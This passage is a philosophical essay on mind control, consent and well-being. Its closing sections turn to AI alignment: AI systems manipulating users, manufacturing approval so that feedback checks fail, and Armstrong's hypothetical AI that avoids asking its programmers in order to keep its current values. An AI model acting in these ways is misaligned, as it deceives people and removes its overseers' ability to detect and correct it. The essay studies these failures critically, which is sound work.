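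Persson and Savulescu make a similar reply to Harris's complaint that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. They say that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion, and that some lessons require too much suffering. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes a couple's systematic abuse of their little daughter and asks why anyone should come to know good and evil if this is what it takes.

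Harris also compares life under the machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu prefer to compare it to a social contract, under which citizens accept laws that restrict them without enslaving them. They admit that the machine goes further than the law, since people can break a law and take the punishment. But the comparison with slavery is stronger than they allow, because a slave with a kind master is still a slave, and the techniques that remove a murderous intention could also control any other motive. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow draws this argument from Pettit's theory of domination and concludes that the machine takes away its subjects' freedom altogether. To answer him, the machine's defenders would have to show that something outside it could limit it to its task, and Persson and Savulescu suggest review by an elected assembly.

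Even so, Sparrow does not rule out that such a technology could be justified all things considered, because immoral acts do so much harm. He thinks we can learn little from the story about the drugs and devices people might really use. Anyone who would reject the machine no matter what it prevents needs a stronger premise than his, namely that a person's right over her own mind holds no matter how many people would otherwise become victims.

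Persson and Savulescu deny this because a right to autonomy does not include a right to commit atrocities. Their reply works better for would-be murderers than for everyone else, because the machine also reads the minds of people who would never hurt anybody. They point out that nobody accuses an all-knowing God of violating their privacy, and they suggest that there may be no right to privacy. But believers think that God is perfectly good, and they have no such assurance about a computer. Persson and Savulescu reply that a God who permits the torture of children may not be perfectly good either. This is an objection to what believers think about God, but it gives nobody else a reason to trust the machine.

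### Preventing wrongs and improving people

Savulescu and Persson's wider project is to make people morally better, but the God Machine is not an example of it. Sparrow objects that changing what someone does, or even how he feels, is not enough to improve him morally. Sedative gas can stop an assault without making the attacker a better person. A few glasses of beer may make someone brave, and ecstasy encourages compassion, but these feelings can lead to bad acts as well as good ones. On many accounts of morality, a better person acts for the right reasons. She helps a man because he needs help, and would not be moved in the same way if he did not.

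The God Machine improves nobody by this standard, and Persson and Savulescu agree. They do not call it moral enhancement, because it takes away the ability to do wrong without strengthening anyone's motive to do right. Harris accuses them of retreating from their 2008 call for compulsory enhancement powerful enough to ensure that nobody would use weapons of mass destruction. Whether or not the accusation is fair, their concession does little to weaken the case for the machine, because preventing a murder saves the victim even if the would-be murderer's character is no better.

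The 2012 paper gives a different example of enhancement. Every day, John, a mathematics professor at Oxford, walks past a woman begging outside his college and looks away. After he starts taking a drug that makes him more empathetic, he feels her suffering more keenly and gives her an apple rather than money, which he believes she would spend unwisely. Savulescu and Persson say that John acts for reasons like anyone else and that the drug has only helped him to see them. Sparrow's test would be whether John, on the drug, would feel the same urge to help someone who needed nothing.

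Savulescu and Persson also argue that enhancement leaves freedom intact whether or not determinism is true. If people can be free even when earlier events determine their choices, then enhancement causes them to choose well more often. If freedom requires choices that nothing determines, then this freedom will limit how well enhancement works. Sparrow objects that freedom is also a relation between people, and a person's new motives may express someone else's will. Extending the argument to full mental control raises another problem, because such control by definition succeeds every time, so a person's freedom could not limit it.

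Young questions whether the God Machine makes sense, given how philosophers usually relate beliefs, desires, intentions and actions. An intention to kill normally arises from a desire to kill. If the machine removes only the intention, the desire remains and seems likely to produce it again. Young imagines a would-be murderer and his intended victim, both of whom know about the machine. The victim might feel no fear, but he would learn that the other man wants him dead, which would be bad for their relationship. Young remarks that it might be better to intervene earlier. A machine with full mental control could do that, so the difficulty does not show that the machine is impossible, but it does cast doubt on Persson and Savulescu's claim that the machine restricts freedom only slightly. A man's wish to kill his brother may depend on years of grievances, and to remove it for good, the machine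 might have to change much of what he thinks and feels about his family.

### Controlling a person for her own happiness

Defenders of the God Machine justify stopping a man by appealing to the people he would have harmed, so they do not have to claim that it benefits him. Someone who wants to control a woman's mind for the sake of her own happiness cannot appeal to such victims and has to show that the control is good for her. Suppose he makes an ambitious, restless violinist permanently content. She gives up the violin, spends her days watching the traffic from her window, and never feels bored or sad again. Whether she is better off depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, and philosophers have three main kinds of theory about that.

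Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain matter. If the violinist's contentment is pleasant enough, a hedonist must conclude that she is better off. Mild contentment might be a poor substitute for the joy of playing well, but the controller could increase the pleasure. A hedonist need not approve of the controller, since he may also believe that people have rights over their own minds. He would then say that the controller had wronged the violinist even though she was better off.

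Desire theorists think a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The violinist used to want a career in music, but now she wants only to sit at her window. Her life is a complete success by her present desires but a failure by her earlier ones. Which desires count matters because a controller can always satisfy someone by changing her desires to match what she already has.

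Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why a desire theorist should not simply add up satisfied desires. He imagined someone offering to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure and does no other harm. You would wake every morning with an intense desire for an injection and always have a supply to hand. You would satisfy thousands of strong desires over your life, but few people would think the addiction had improved it. Parfit suggested counting only a person's preferences about her life as a whole. This explains why the addiction is no benefit, but a controller could rewrite the violinist's preferences about her whole life too. A desire theorist who thinks the controller has harmed her must therefore either give authority to her earlier desires or discount those the controller produced.

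Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists typically include knowledge, friendship and achievement, so they would say the violinist has lost a great deal. But they need not object to control in general. A controller could make a lonely, idle man sociable and hard-working, and his life would then contain more friendship and achievement. The control itself would count as a loss to him only if autonomy were on the list, and even then his gains might outweigh it.

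### The experience machine

Robert Nozick argued against hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining that scientists could float you in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose your experiences in advance, two years' worth at a time, and while in the tank you would believe they were real. Nozick thought that people would refuse. They want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and a body floating in a tank is neither courageous nor kind. If refusing is sensible, then something matters besides how a life feels from the inside.

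The traffic the violinist watches is real, so her case is less like the tank of Nozick's experience machine than like his transformation machine, which would turn people into whatever sort of person they wished to be. Nozick doubted that anyone would use it and then climb into the tank, so he concluded that something matters besides what people experience and what they are like. What disturbed him most about such machines was that they would live people's lives for them. The same worry applies to the violinist, who did not even choose what sort of person the controller would make her.

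Later experiments suggest that people have other reasons for refusing the tank. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine and could now leave. About half chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, nearly nine in ten when told they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and about half when told they were rich artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people who reject Nozick's offer may be showing a general preference for the life they already have rather than a special concern for reality.

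Dan Weijers found in 2014 that a large majority still rejected Nozick's original offer, but opinion was split roughly evenly on what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported in 2018 that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them such experiences than to have scientists connect them to a machine, which suggests that some people dislike the electrodes and the tank.

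These experiments record what people say they would choose, which may differ from what they think would be good for them. A father might refuse the machine for his children's sake, even if he expected to be happier in it. Still, the results make it harder to argue that hedonism must be false because everyone would refuse. But they do little to justify what the violinist's controller did. If people are attached to the lives they already have, he took away something she valued, and a hedonist can ignore this only by insisting that she no longer minds.

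### Whether an unwanted change benefits anyone

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, argued in lectures published in 1990 that nothing can make a person's life better if she sees no value in it. For example, a government that forces a man to pray does not improve his life if he thinks that prayer is pointless. Dworkin also held that a person's endorsement does not count if the means of changing her reduced her ability to judge the change on its merits. On this view, a controller who makes the violinist approve of her new life in this way has not benefited her, so he cannot claim that the benefit to her outweighs the wrong he did her.

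Dworkin's condition is plausible for religious faith, friendship and career choice, whose value to a person seems to depend partly on her own attitude to them. It is less plausible for pain. If a controller relieved a woman's agony against her wishes, she would seem to be better off, even if she had a religious reason for enduring it and the controller had no right to interfere. So the case for controlling a person for her own good is stronger when the controller removes her suffering than when he gives her something new to live for.

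To justify what he did to the violinist, the controller would have to reject Dworkin's condition, defend a theory of well-being on which her new life is better than her old one, and show that the improvement outweighs her complaint. Her defenders would need to refute him on only one of these points. The unwilling addict is a much better candidate for help, because he wanted to be rid of his craving before anyone interfered.

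## The view that everything depends on the person's consent

If the unwilling addict had agreed to lose his craving, few people would think he had a complaint afterwards. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes consent as the way competent adults permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights, as a patient does when she lets a surgeon cut her open. Some people infer that controlling someone's mind is acceptable if and only if she consents. On this view, the barista's secret antidepressant is wrong, and so is the God Machine, because its builders altered people as embryos, before they could consent. The view also lets each person decide what makes her own life go well, so nobody has to choose a theory of well-being for her.

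Much of the view's appeal comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how, during the twentieth century, doctors stopped assuming that they knew best and patients took charge of their own care. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to the cruelty of Nazi experiments, calls a research subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". But a system that controls minds could change the very attitudes that lead a person to accept or refuse it, which most medical treatments don't do.

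Suppose Ruth, a translator, has severe depression that several drugs have failed to relieve. A clinic offers her a system that can set her mood, and she agrees to use it. A year later she feels well, but she still minds that reviewers ignore her work and that she and her sister have drifted apart. She then authorises the system to set what she cares about too, choosing whatever concerns would best suit her life.

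### The conditions of valid consent

On the usual account, Ruth's consent is valid only if she has the capacity to decide, understands what she is authorising and agrees voluntarily. If the treatment continues, she must also be able to withdraw. A reference article also titled *Informed Consent* gives a longer list of conditions by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which separates deciding in favour of a plan from authorising it. Ruth might decide that mood control is her best option without having told the clinic to go ahead.

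Capacity is the ability to understand a choice, weigh it and reach a decision. Severe depression doesn't automatically take this ability away, but a woman who is certain that nothing will ever help her may give too little weight to a real chance of recovery. The treatment might therefore restore the capacity she needed to consent to it. *On Off Discrepancies in medical decision making* (Meier and DSa, 2025) discusses a similar problem in patients with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver current to the brain. Stimulation can affect both a patient's capacity to make medical decisions and which option she chooses. If a patient seems to lack capacity, the paper proposes that doctors turn the device off if it is on, or on if it is off, in case this helps. If she already has capacity, it proposes the same switch to find out whether her choice changes.

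Ruth's clinic could also ask her with the system on and with it off. If she agrees to mood control both times, the clinic has good evidence that she wants it. If she agrees only with the system on, the evidence is hard to interpret, because she may refuse out of hopelessness when it is off and agree out of artificial contentment when it is on. The method also assumes that switching a device off undoes its effects. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man whose doctors switched off his stimulator during a manic episode. His movement symptoms returned at once, but the mania persisted. If the system changed what Ruth cares about, that change might also persist, and her answer with the system off might still reflect the values it gave her.

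Her two authorisations also differ in whether they meet the condition of understanding. In the first case, Ruth remembers being well, so she has some idea of what a better mood would be like, and the clinic can warn her about side effects. The second covers whatever the system chooses, which might be caring less about reviews or no longer caring about her sister. She can't understand what she is authorising if the system has yet to choose it. She would do better to name the change she wants, such as an end to her envy of other translators.

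Consent is voluntary only if nobody obtained it by threats or manipulation. Ruth's illness leaves her few alternatives, but that doesn't by itself invalidate her consent, since patients with cancer can validly agree to surgery in the same position. The greater worry is that the system, if it had access to her mind before she signed, could have produced both the signature and her sincere belief that she had decided freely. Obtaining her first consent before the system has any access can avoid this problem, but the problem remains for her second, because by then the system has been setting her mood for a year. The clinic could switch the system off for some weeks before asking her again, at the risk of a relapse.

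### Withdrawing from a system that can change the wish to withdraw

Doctors usually take a patient's continued attendance as a sign that she is still willing, since an unwilling patient would complain or stay at home. But if the system detects that Ruth is beginning to regret her treatment and removes the regret, she will keep attending whether or not she would otherwise have wanted to stop, so the clinic can learn nothing from her attendance.

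A power to withdraw is meant to let Ruth's own later judgement decide whether the treatment continues. If the system removes her regret, its operator has made that decision for her, even if, as the clinic might answer, she is now willing to continue. This could happen without the operator intending it. Dissatisfaction often prompts people to reconsider, and a system that kept Ruth uniformly cheerful might stop her from ever doing so.

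If the operator promised never to alter Ruth's wish to withdraw, she would be protected only as long as the operator kept the promise. Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination. Ruth needs a limit that the operator cannot lift. For example, her authorisation could expire on a fixed date, and an independent doctor could ask her to renew it after a period without the system. She does not need to be able to stop the system at every moment. A patient under general anaesthetic cannot stop the surgeon halfway, but the operation ends within hours and the patient wakes up able to complain.

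### Consent given beforehand

In Homer's story, Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens safely, and to ignore him if he begs for release. Writers on medical ethics call similar arrangements Ulysses contracts. For instance, while he is well, a man with bipolar disorder may ask his doctors to treat his next manic episode even if he refuses at the time. He knows from experience what mania does to his judgement, and the contract lapses when he recovers. Ruth could sensibly make such a contract about her mood. If hopelessness has led her to abandon earlier treatments, she might ask the clinic to ignore her refusals for the first six weeks.

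One patient with a brain stimulator made a much harder choice. Without stimulation he was clear-headed but bedridden. With it he could move acceptably and look after himself, but he was manic, and his doctors found no setting in between. They asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, when they considered him competent. He chose stimulation, and in accordance with his wishes they had him legally committed to a psychiatric ward. So a person can knowingly agree to a mental state in which others will no longer treat his decisions as competent. But his doctors could still switch off the stimulator and ask him again, which they could not do if the treatment had permanently changed what he wanted.

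A Ulysses contract about Ruth's values is harder to defend. If she asks the clinic to ignore any later objection to her new concerns, she may be well when she objects and have simply changed her mind. The ropes also restrained only Ulysses' body. He still longed for the Sirens and could say so, whereas a system with full mental control could remove the longing.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery. His reason was that others should respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and this choice gives up all future use of it. Robert Nozick disagreed, and thought a free society would allow such a sale. His conclusion follows if consent settles everything, and many people will take that as a reason to doubt that it does.

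Mill's argument allows some permanent choices. A woman who donates a kidney cannot have it back, but she still controls the rest of her life. Ruth would be doing something similar if she asked for one permanent change, such as losing her envy, and the clinic then dismantled the system. Her standing permission for someone else to set whatever she cares about is closer to selling herself into slavery, because she would give up every later choice about her values.

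The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), doubts that people can choose such changes rationally in the ordinary way. She imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it recommend it warmly, but no human can imagine what it is like, and it would change what you want. You might reject the change now but welcome it once your preferences had changed. Ruth faces the same difficulty in imagining not caring about language. Reports from the clinic's other patients would not help her much, because they judge their new lives by their new values.

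People choose to have children and to emigrate without being able to imagine the result, and nobody thinks their consent is invalid. So Paul's argument does not show that Ruth cannot consent, but it does undermine the inference that a change must be good for her because she agreed to it. Farbod Akhlaghi has argued that people have a right to discover for themselves who they will become through a choice of this kind, because discovering this is part of making their own lives. A new parent does much of the work of becoming a different person himself, over years, whereas Ruth would make one decision and the system would then change her.

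It is also unclear who has the authority to sign. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes that someone facing such a decision should think of herself as a collective of selves with different values. If he is right, the Ruth who signs is only one member of the collective, and her present values should not automatically override those of the Ruth who will live with the result.

### Approval given afterwards

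Suppose instead that the system changes Ruth's values without asking, and she is delighted. Her approval might seem to make up for the missing consent, as when an adult thanks his parents for the piano lessons he hated as a child.

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill to test this idea. He is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would instantly replace these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and leave him better satisfied over his lifetime. Michael St. Jules, who writes on ethics, changes the new passion to reading about science, so that contempt for television cannot explain people's reluctance to take the pill. He also specifies that the pill involves no deception and that Arneson would have been very happy without it.

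St. Jules argues that if Arneson prefers to keep his attachments, the pill would be worse for him, however satisfied it made him. Judged by his current attitudes, he would lose Sam and nearly everything else he loves. His new enthusiasm for science articles cannot make up for this loss, because it would exist only if he took the pill. If he refuses, he will have no such desire left unsatisfied. St. Jules compares this with the view in population ethics that we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create happy people. He thinks we likewise have reason to satisfy the preferences people already have, but no reason to create new ones just so that we can satisfy them.

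One of his critics objects that the argument needs a way to decide which attitudes count. If only Arneson's attitudes at the moment of choice count, we would have to ignore changes that are coming anyway, such as those of a teenager about to outgrow his tastes. If we instead count the attitudes Arneson would have without intervention, we would have no reason to stop him from swallowing the pill by mistake, since he would soon be glad he had taken it. St. Jules admits that he is not fully committed to the rule behind his argument, that we should treat others as they would have us treat them.

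Another critic points out that replacing desires is sometimes good, as when a child develops new interests. St. Jules replies that the child was often already disposed to enjoy those activities. As a compromise, the same critic suggests that a gain in happiness can justify changing someone's values only if it outweighs the degree to which she is no longer the same person. This would explain why a small change to Ruth's ambitions seems less troubling than the loss of everything she cares about.

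Even St. Jules allows that a pill may be better for someone who would otherwise suffer a great deal, so on his view Ruth's mood treatment could benefit her. Her later delight in her new values is weaker support for the second change, because this kind of approval can depend on which change came last. If a second pill restored Arneson's love for Sam, he might regard the first pill as a terrible mistake.

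The man whose mania outlasted his stimulation sincerely approved of his state without understanding how the device had affected him. After he had spent six weeks in hospital, he and his family asked his doctors to reactivate it. The doctors increased the stimulation gradually, and he regained control of his movements and his good mood without becoming manic again. But he never saw any connection between the stimulation and his manic episode. His family's agreement carries some weight because their brains had not been stimulated. Ruth's approval would likewise carry more weight if she knew what the system had done and had judged it with abilities the system had not altered, but under full mental control nobody could be sure that she had any such abilities left.

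### Beings designed to want to serve

A designer could avoid overriding anyone's desires by creating a being that approved of its situation from the start. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, considers future AI systems that matter morally, are about as intelligent as people, and are designed to want only to serve human beings. They enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and may leave whenever they like. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends making robots that want to serve. Bales thinks that designing AI systems to want this would impair their autonomy, and that this is a strong reason against making them, although other considerations might outweigh it.

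Part of Bales's argument is that none of the servants' desires is independent of someone else's. A servant cooks because a human wants to eat, and vacuums because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares the servants with a wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Bales thinks she lacks self-respect, and that the servants would lack it more completely, since even she must have some desires of her own.

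The other part is that the makers chose the servants' desires for their own benefit and left the servants with nothing that could lead them to change their minds. Bales considers the reply that the servants are no worse off, because they would otherwise never have existed. He answers that an act can wrong someone without making her worse off. For example, a husband wrongs his wife if he changes her restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life.

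Bales relies on a theory of autonomy that considers a person's history and her relations with others, so someone who thinks autonomy depends only on how her desires fit together can reject his conclusion. Still, his example of the servants shows that freedom to leave does little for a being whose maker has ensured that it will never want to. Ruth differs from the servants because she existed before her values were changed and could give or refuse permission. Bales also suspects that a created being can be autonomous if its maker chose its goals to help it flourish and left it substantial freedom in pursuing them. If he is right, it matters whom Ruth's new values serve. A clinic that made her love paying its fees would be treating her much as the makers treat their servants. The parallel is far weaker if the clinic revives her affection for her sister at her request.

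### Consent that a person would have given

The clinic might also claim that it need not ask Ruth, because she would agree if she were thinking clearly. Doctors reason like this when they operate on an unconscious accident victim. To apply the idea to Ruth, we need to know what "thinking clearly" means. Philosophers have proposed definitions for a related purpose, to say which desires are rational or what is good for a person, and Murphy (1999) quotes two. Richard Brandt called a desire irrational if it could not survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly confronts it with the relevant facts. Peter Railton identified a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances.

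Either definition might count against some of what Ruth wants when she is depressed, such as her wish to avoid her sister if it rests on a false belief that her sister despises her. But the result may depend on how someone presents the facts. A vivid account of her sister's loneliness might lead Ruth to want company, while an equally accurate account of the pleasures of solitude might lead her to want to be alone. A system that could predict her response to every presentation could pick the one that produced the answer its operator wanted.

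Even a reliable prediction that Ruth would consent is not permission. Ronald Dworkin remarked that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If Ruth can answer, the clinic can ask her, and if she refuses, going ahead because she would agree if she were better informed means overruling her. Predicted consent is more useful when nobody can ask. Suppose Ruth's depression became so severe that she could neither speak nor respond. The clinic could plausibly claim that she would agree to an improvement in mood just large enough for her to decide the rest herself, but not that she would agree to new values.

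### Changes that people steer themselves

Ruth's signature, her later approval and her imagined agreement each concern her view at a single moment. Nora Ammann considers the whole process of change in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, and in related essays. She argues that human values change over a lifetime, that some of these changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect them. In her view, a change's legitimacy depends on how it came about, whatever the merits of the new values.

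In each of Ammann's examples, someone comes to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate because he directed it himself and could have stopped at any point, while the cult's methods undermined Elsa's ability to do either. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after watching videos that a recommender system keeps supplying. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, because Finley never set out to love jazz but kept more control than Elsa.

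Ruth could use the system in a similar way to Daniel. It might make her sister's company slightly easier to enjoy, and Ruth would then visit her, think about how it went and decide whether to go further. She would have many chances to change course, rather than the one that her blanket authorisation gives her.

One critic of Ammann imagines a pill that makes you one per cent more like a mass murderer and comes with a million dollars. Each pill makes you more willing to take the next, so you could choose freely at every step and end up as someone you would have dreaded becoming. To prevent this, you might sign a legal agreement that restricts your future self. But if your future self disagreed with its terms, it would be unclear whether enforcing it protected or violated your self-determination. Ammann accepts that self-determination does not settle every case and calls her account provisional.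 The example suggests that small steps are not enough for Ruth. She also needs to compare the result with where she started, and someone who knew her before the treatment could help.

Another critic compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway would be dangerous. A person might approve of such a change before and after it, but be unable to change course during it. Ammann concedes that her standard would forbid some good changes, such as pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. She accepts this because she thinks that giving up the standard risks much worse. Defenders of the God Machine would consider the loss too great, since the button would save everyone who would otherwise die in wars.

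Ammann also argues that preventing legitimate change can be a harm. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from taking up new pursuits would be oppressive, even if it left their existing values untouched. She adapts Mill's argument that people should keep the freedom to change their minds because they have so often been wrong about what is valuable. She also borrows C. Thi Nguyen's idea that simple measures can replace the richer values they stand for, as when students pursue grades and stop noticing their own curiosity. An AI assistant that suggested hobbies based only on a man's present tastes could have a similar effect, because he might never encounter anything that would change them.

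One reader objects that people do not want their most basic values to change, and that only their view of how to serve those values changes. The reader admits that people often can't tell which of their values are basic. If Ruth can't tell, a clinic that froze her values on the day she signed might preserve a mistake she would otherwise have corrected.

### What a person could agree to

Ruth can validly consent to the system setting her mood if the clinic keeps within certain limits. The system should relieve her depression but leave her able to feel grief and regret, since she may need both to judge what is happening to her. It must not alter her beliefs about the treatment or any wish she has to stop it. Her consent should expire after a fixed period, and someone independent of the clinic should then turn the system off and ask her whether to renew it. She can also agree in advance that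 the clinic may ignore her refusals for a few weeks, if she knows from experience how her illness affects her decisions.

Consent could also justify a single, specific change, such as removing a phobia or the unwilling addict's craving, provided the power ends once the change is made. Changes to what a person values need more caution, because she may be unable to imagine the result, and her later approval will be poor evidence that she was right. Ruth could agree to small changes she has chosen herself, with long enough pauses between them for her to turn back. A large and permanent change to her values is harder to justify, even if she asks for it clearly and the clinic then dismantles the system. If she came to regret it, she could blame only her own earlier decision, but the change would have made her a somewhat different person from the one who decided.

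Ruth's open-ended second authorisation fails these conditions. She could not validly sign over full, ongoing control of her mind, because she could withdraw only if some part of her judgement stayed out of the controller's reach. Someone who shares Nozick's view of slavery may still hold her to what she signed, but would have to rely entirely on the consent she gave that day, since anything she said afterwards might be the controller's doing.

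## Whether such a system could be safe if its aims were good

Ruth needed protection from her clinic because its interests might differ from hers. Suppose instead that a system had full control over people's minds and aimed only at what was good for them. Some people think it would be safe, since misusing its power would not serve its aims. Others think nobody could safely rely on it, because people could neither check whether its aims were good nor correct them if they weren't.

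In a 2025 essay, the first in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith defines safety as avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and end up dominating the planet. He lists manipulating users as one of these ways. He does not count people voluntarily handing power to AI as a loss of control, but a system with full mental control could make them want to do so. To be safe, such a system would also have to leave people able to notice and correct mistakes.

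### The case for relying on good aims

An anaesthetist could kill any of her patients, but they are safe with her because she doesn't want to. A participant in the online discussion *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* suggests that a superintelligence could likewise be able to manipulate people but have no wish to. People would decide what they wanted without its interference and tell it, and it would carry out their wishes as they intended. If they asked for something disastrous, it would first check that they meant it.

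A system that cared about people would also have a reason to leave their minds alone, since most people want to make their own decisions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should begin from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He guessed that such people would want the superintelligence to set a few background rules, simple enough for anyone to learn, rather than perfect every detail of their lives.

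Another participant in the online discussion uses "slack" to mean the room that a superintelligence leaves for human choice. A system that left no slack would make you take a sip of water three seconds earlier if that were even very slightly better, while one that left some would let you drink when you liked, even if it could predict when you would.

The person who started the discussion argues that any superintelligence would control people's choices, because it would foresee how they would react to whatever it did. For example, a woman might ask such a system whether to leave her job. It can predict that one honest answer would lead her to resign, and that another honest answer, or silence, would lead her to stay. Whatever it does will therefore determine her decision. If this is right, builders cannot make a superintelligence without power over minds, and safety depends on giving it the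 right aims at the first attempt.

This argument is flawed because foreseeing an effect is not the same as aiming at it. A doctor who tells a patient she has cancer knows the news will upset her, but doesn't choose his words to upset her. Similarly, the system could give the woman its most accurate answer, whatever she then decided. It could also avoid predicting her decision, as one participant suggests. Still, the argument shows that banning devices that act on the brain would not remove the whole problem, because a superintelligence might gain a good deal of control just by talking. That is no reason to give it direct power over desires and moods as well.

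### Approval that the system could have produced

Anyone who relies on a system's good aims has to know that it has them. People usually judge a new product partly by how its users react, and they could judge a system with limited influence that way too. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why this method fails when the system fully controls its users' mental states. The following illustration is the author's own, and its figures are invented.

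Before a trial, the builders think there is a 90% chance that their system is good. They expect people to approve of 95% of good systems and 30% of bad ones, since some harms are hard to notice. If people approve, the probability that the system is good is

(0.90 × 0.95) ÷ (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30) = 0.855 ÷ 0.885, or about 97%.

If people disapprove, it is

(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.70) = 0.045 ÷ 0.115, or about 39%.

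Now suppose that the system has full mental control and makes everybody approve of it, whether it is good or bad. The calculation becomes

(0.90 × 1) ÷ (0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 1) = 90%.

The builders have learned nothing from the trial, and a million more satisfied users would not change the figure. Their main loss is the chance of a warning. In the ordinary trial, disapproval would have cut their confidence to 39%, and they would presumably have stopped.

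A defender might object that a good system would never manufacture approval. In that case people would approve of 95% of good systems and 100% of bad ones, so approval would slightly lower the probability that the system was good. Complaints would be reassuring, because only a good system would allow them. But this inference assumes that a bad system would suppress every complaint, which the builders cannot know.

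The 90% came from evidence that the system could not have affected, such as studies of its design before anyone switched it on. So it could be reasonable to believe that a mental controller was good. But once it was running, the builders could not use people's reactions to check that belief.

### Asking the system what it is trying to do

The builders might try to examine the system's motives directly. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if, roughly, it helps its users and keeps them in control. *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) illustrates the idea with a valet whose ageing billionaire employer asks for the family photo albums while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The valet could favour one grandnephew by choosing which photos to put on top. A fair valet would bring a representative selection.

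But suppose the billionaire wants to give his money to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. He has only vague ideas about this, so almost any way of teaching him will shape what he comes to value. Armstrong argues that the valet can't avoid improper influence here without first working out the billionaire's real values. Forbidding threats, lies and other crude methods wouldn't help if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation.

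In the comments on *The limits of corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that what matters is what the system is trying to do. He would ask it what it hoped to achieve in a conversation, and if it said it wanted him to believe something, he would tell it to stop. If it lied, he thought he would probably notice inconsistencies by asking further questions, unless the deception was very elaborate. Rohin Shah, another researcher, also thought people could learn to test an AI's motives. Armstrong responded that truthful answers can easily mislead people, although he had some hope of training AI to inform people accurately.

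Wei Dai, another commenter, described a failure that involves no bad motive. An honest AI offers to explain the arguments for and against some moral view, but its understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased. It answers every question truthfully and still convinces its user of something false. Christiano agreed that such errors could happen, and said that the AI should follow the user's current values, not the ones he started with. Wei Dai worried that small errors could then compound, because each one would change the values that guided the next conversation.

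Christiano pointed out that other things also change people's values without their approval. He thought compulsory schooling, new kinds of work, weaker family ties and the decline of religion might have done more of this over the last few centuries than AI would. But people could still complain about all of those changes. Christiano's test would also be much weaker against full mental control than against a persuasive talker, because it relies on the questioner noticing that something is wrong, which the system could prevent.

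### Systems that can influence their own aims

Few people think programmers could write out everything a good system should value, so many have proposed that AI learn its values from people instead. But as Armstrong (2015) describes in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, the system already has some values while it is learning new ones, so it may have a reason to influence what it learns.

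His example is an AI that is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and thinks each is 50% likely to be right. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth one point if baking is right, and each death is worth one point if killing is right. It can also ask its programmers, whose answer will settle the matter. Suppose it has worked out that they will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake a cake and score one point. If it doesn't ask, it will remain undecided and cause three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would ask.

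A rational person cannot use ignorance of facts in this way. Before the ordinary trial in the illustration above, the builders know that there is an 88.5% chance of approval, which would take their confidence to about 97%, and an 11.5% chance of disapproval, which would take it to about 39%. The weighted average is 90%, which is what they believe already. If they were certain that the trial would convince them, they ought to be convinced beforehand. Armstrong proposes a similar rule for values, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every action *a* open to the AI and every set of values *u* that might be correct,

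E[P(*u* is correct | *a*)] = P(*u* is correct).

The AI's actions must not change, on average, how likely it thinks any set of values is to be correct. The AI in the example breaks this rule because asking would predictably raise the probability of "cake" from 50% to 100%.

Armstrong found that the rule was still too weak. Suppose the AI does not yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, but expects the programmers to say the harder option is right. Their answer favours neither cakes nor deaths on average, so asking does not break the rule. But the AI would still rather not hear the answer, because hearing it would lower its expected score from 1.5 points to one. To prevent this, the rule must also hold given any fact the AI might learn. Armstrong says it is unclear how to design an AI that meets this stricter condition.

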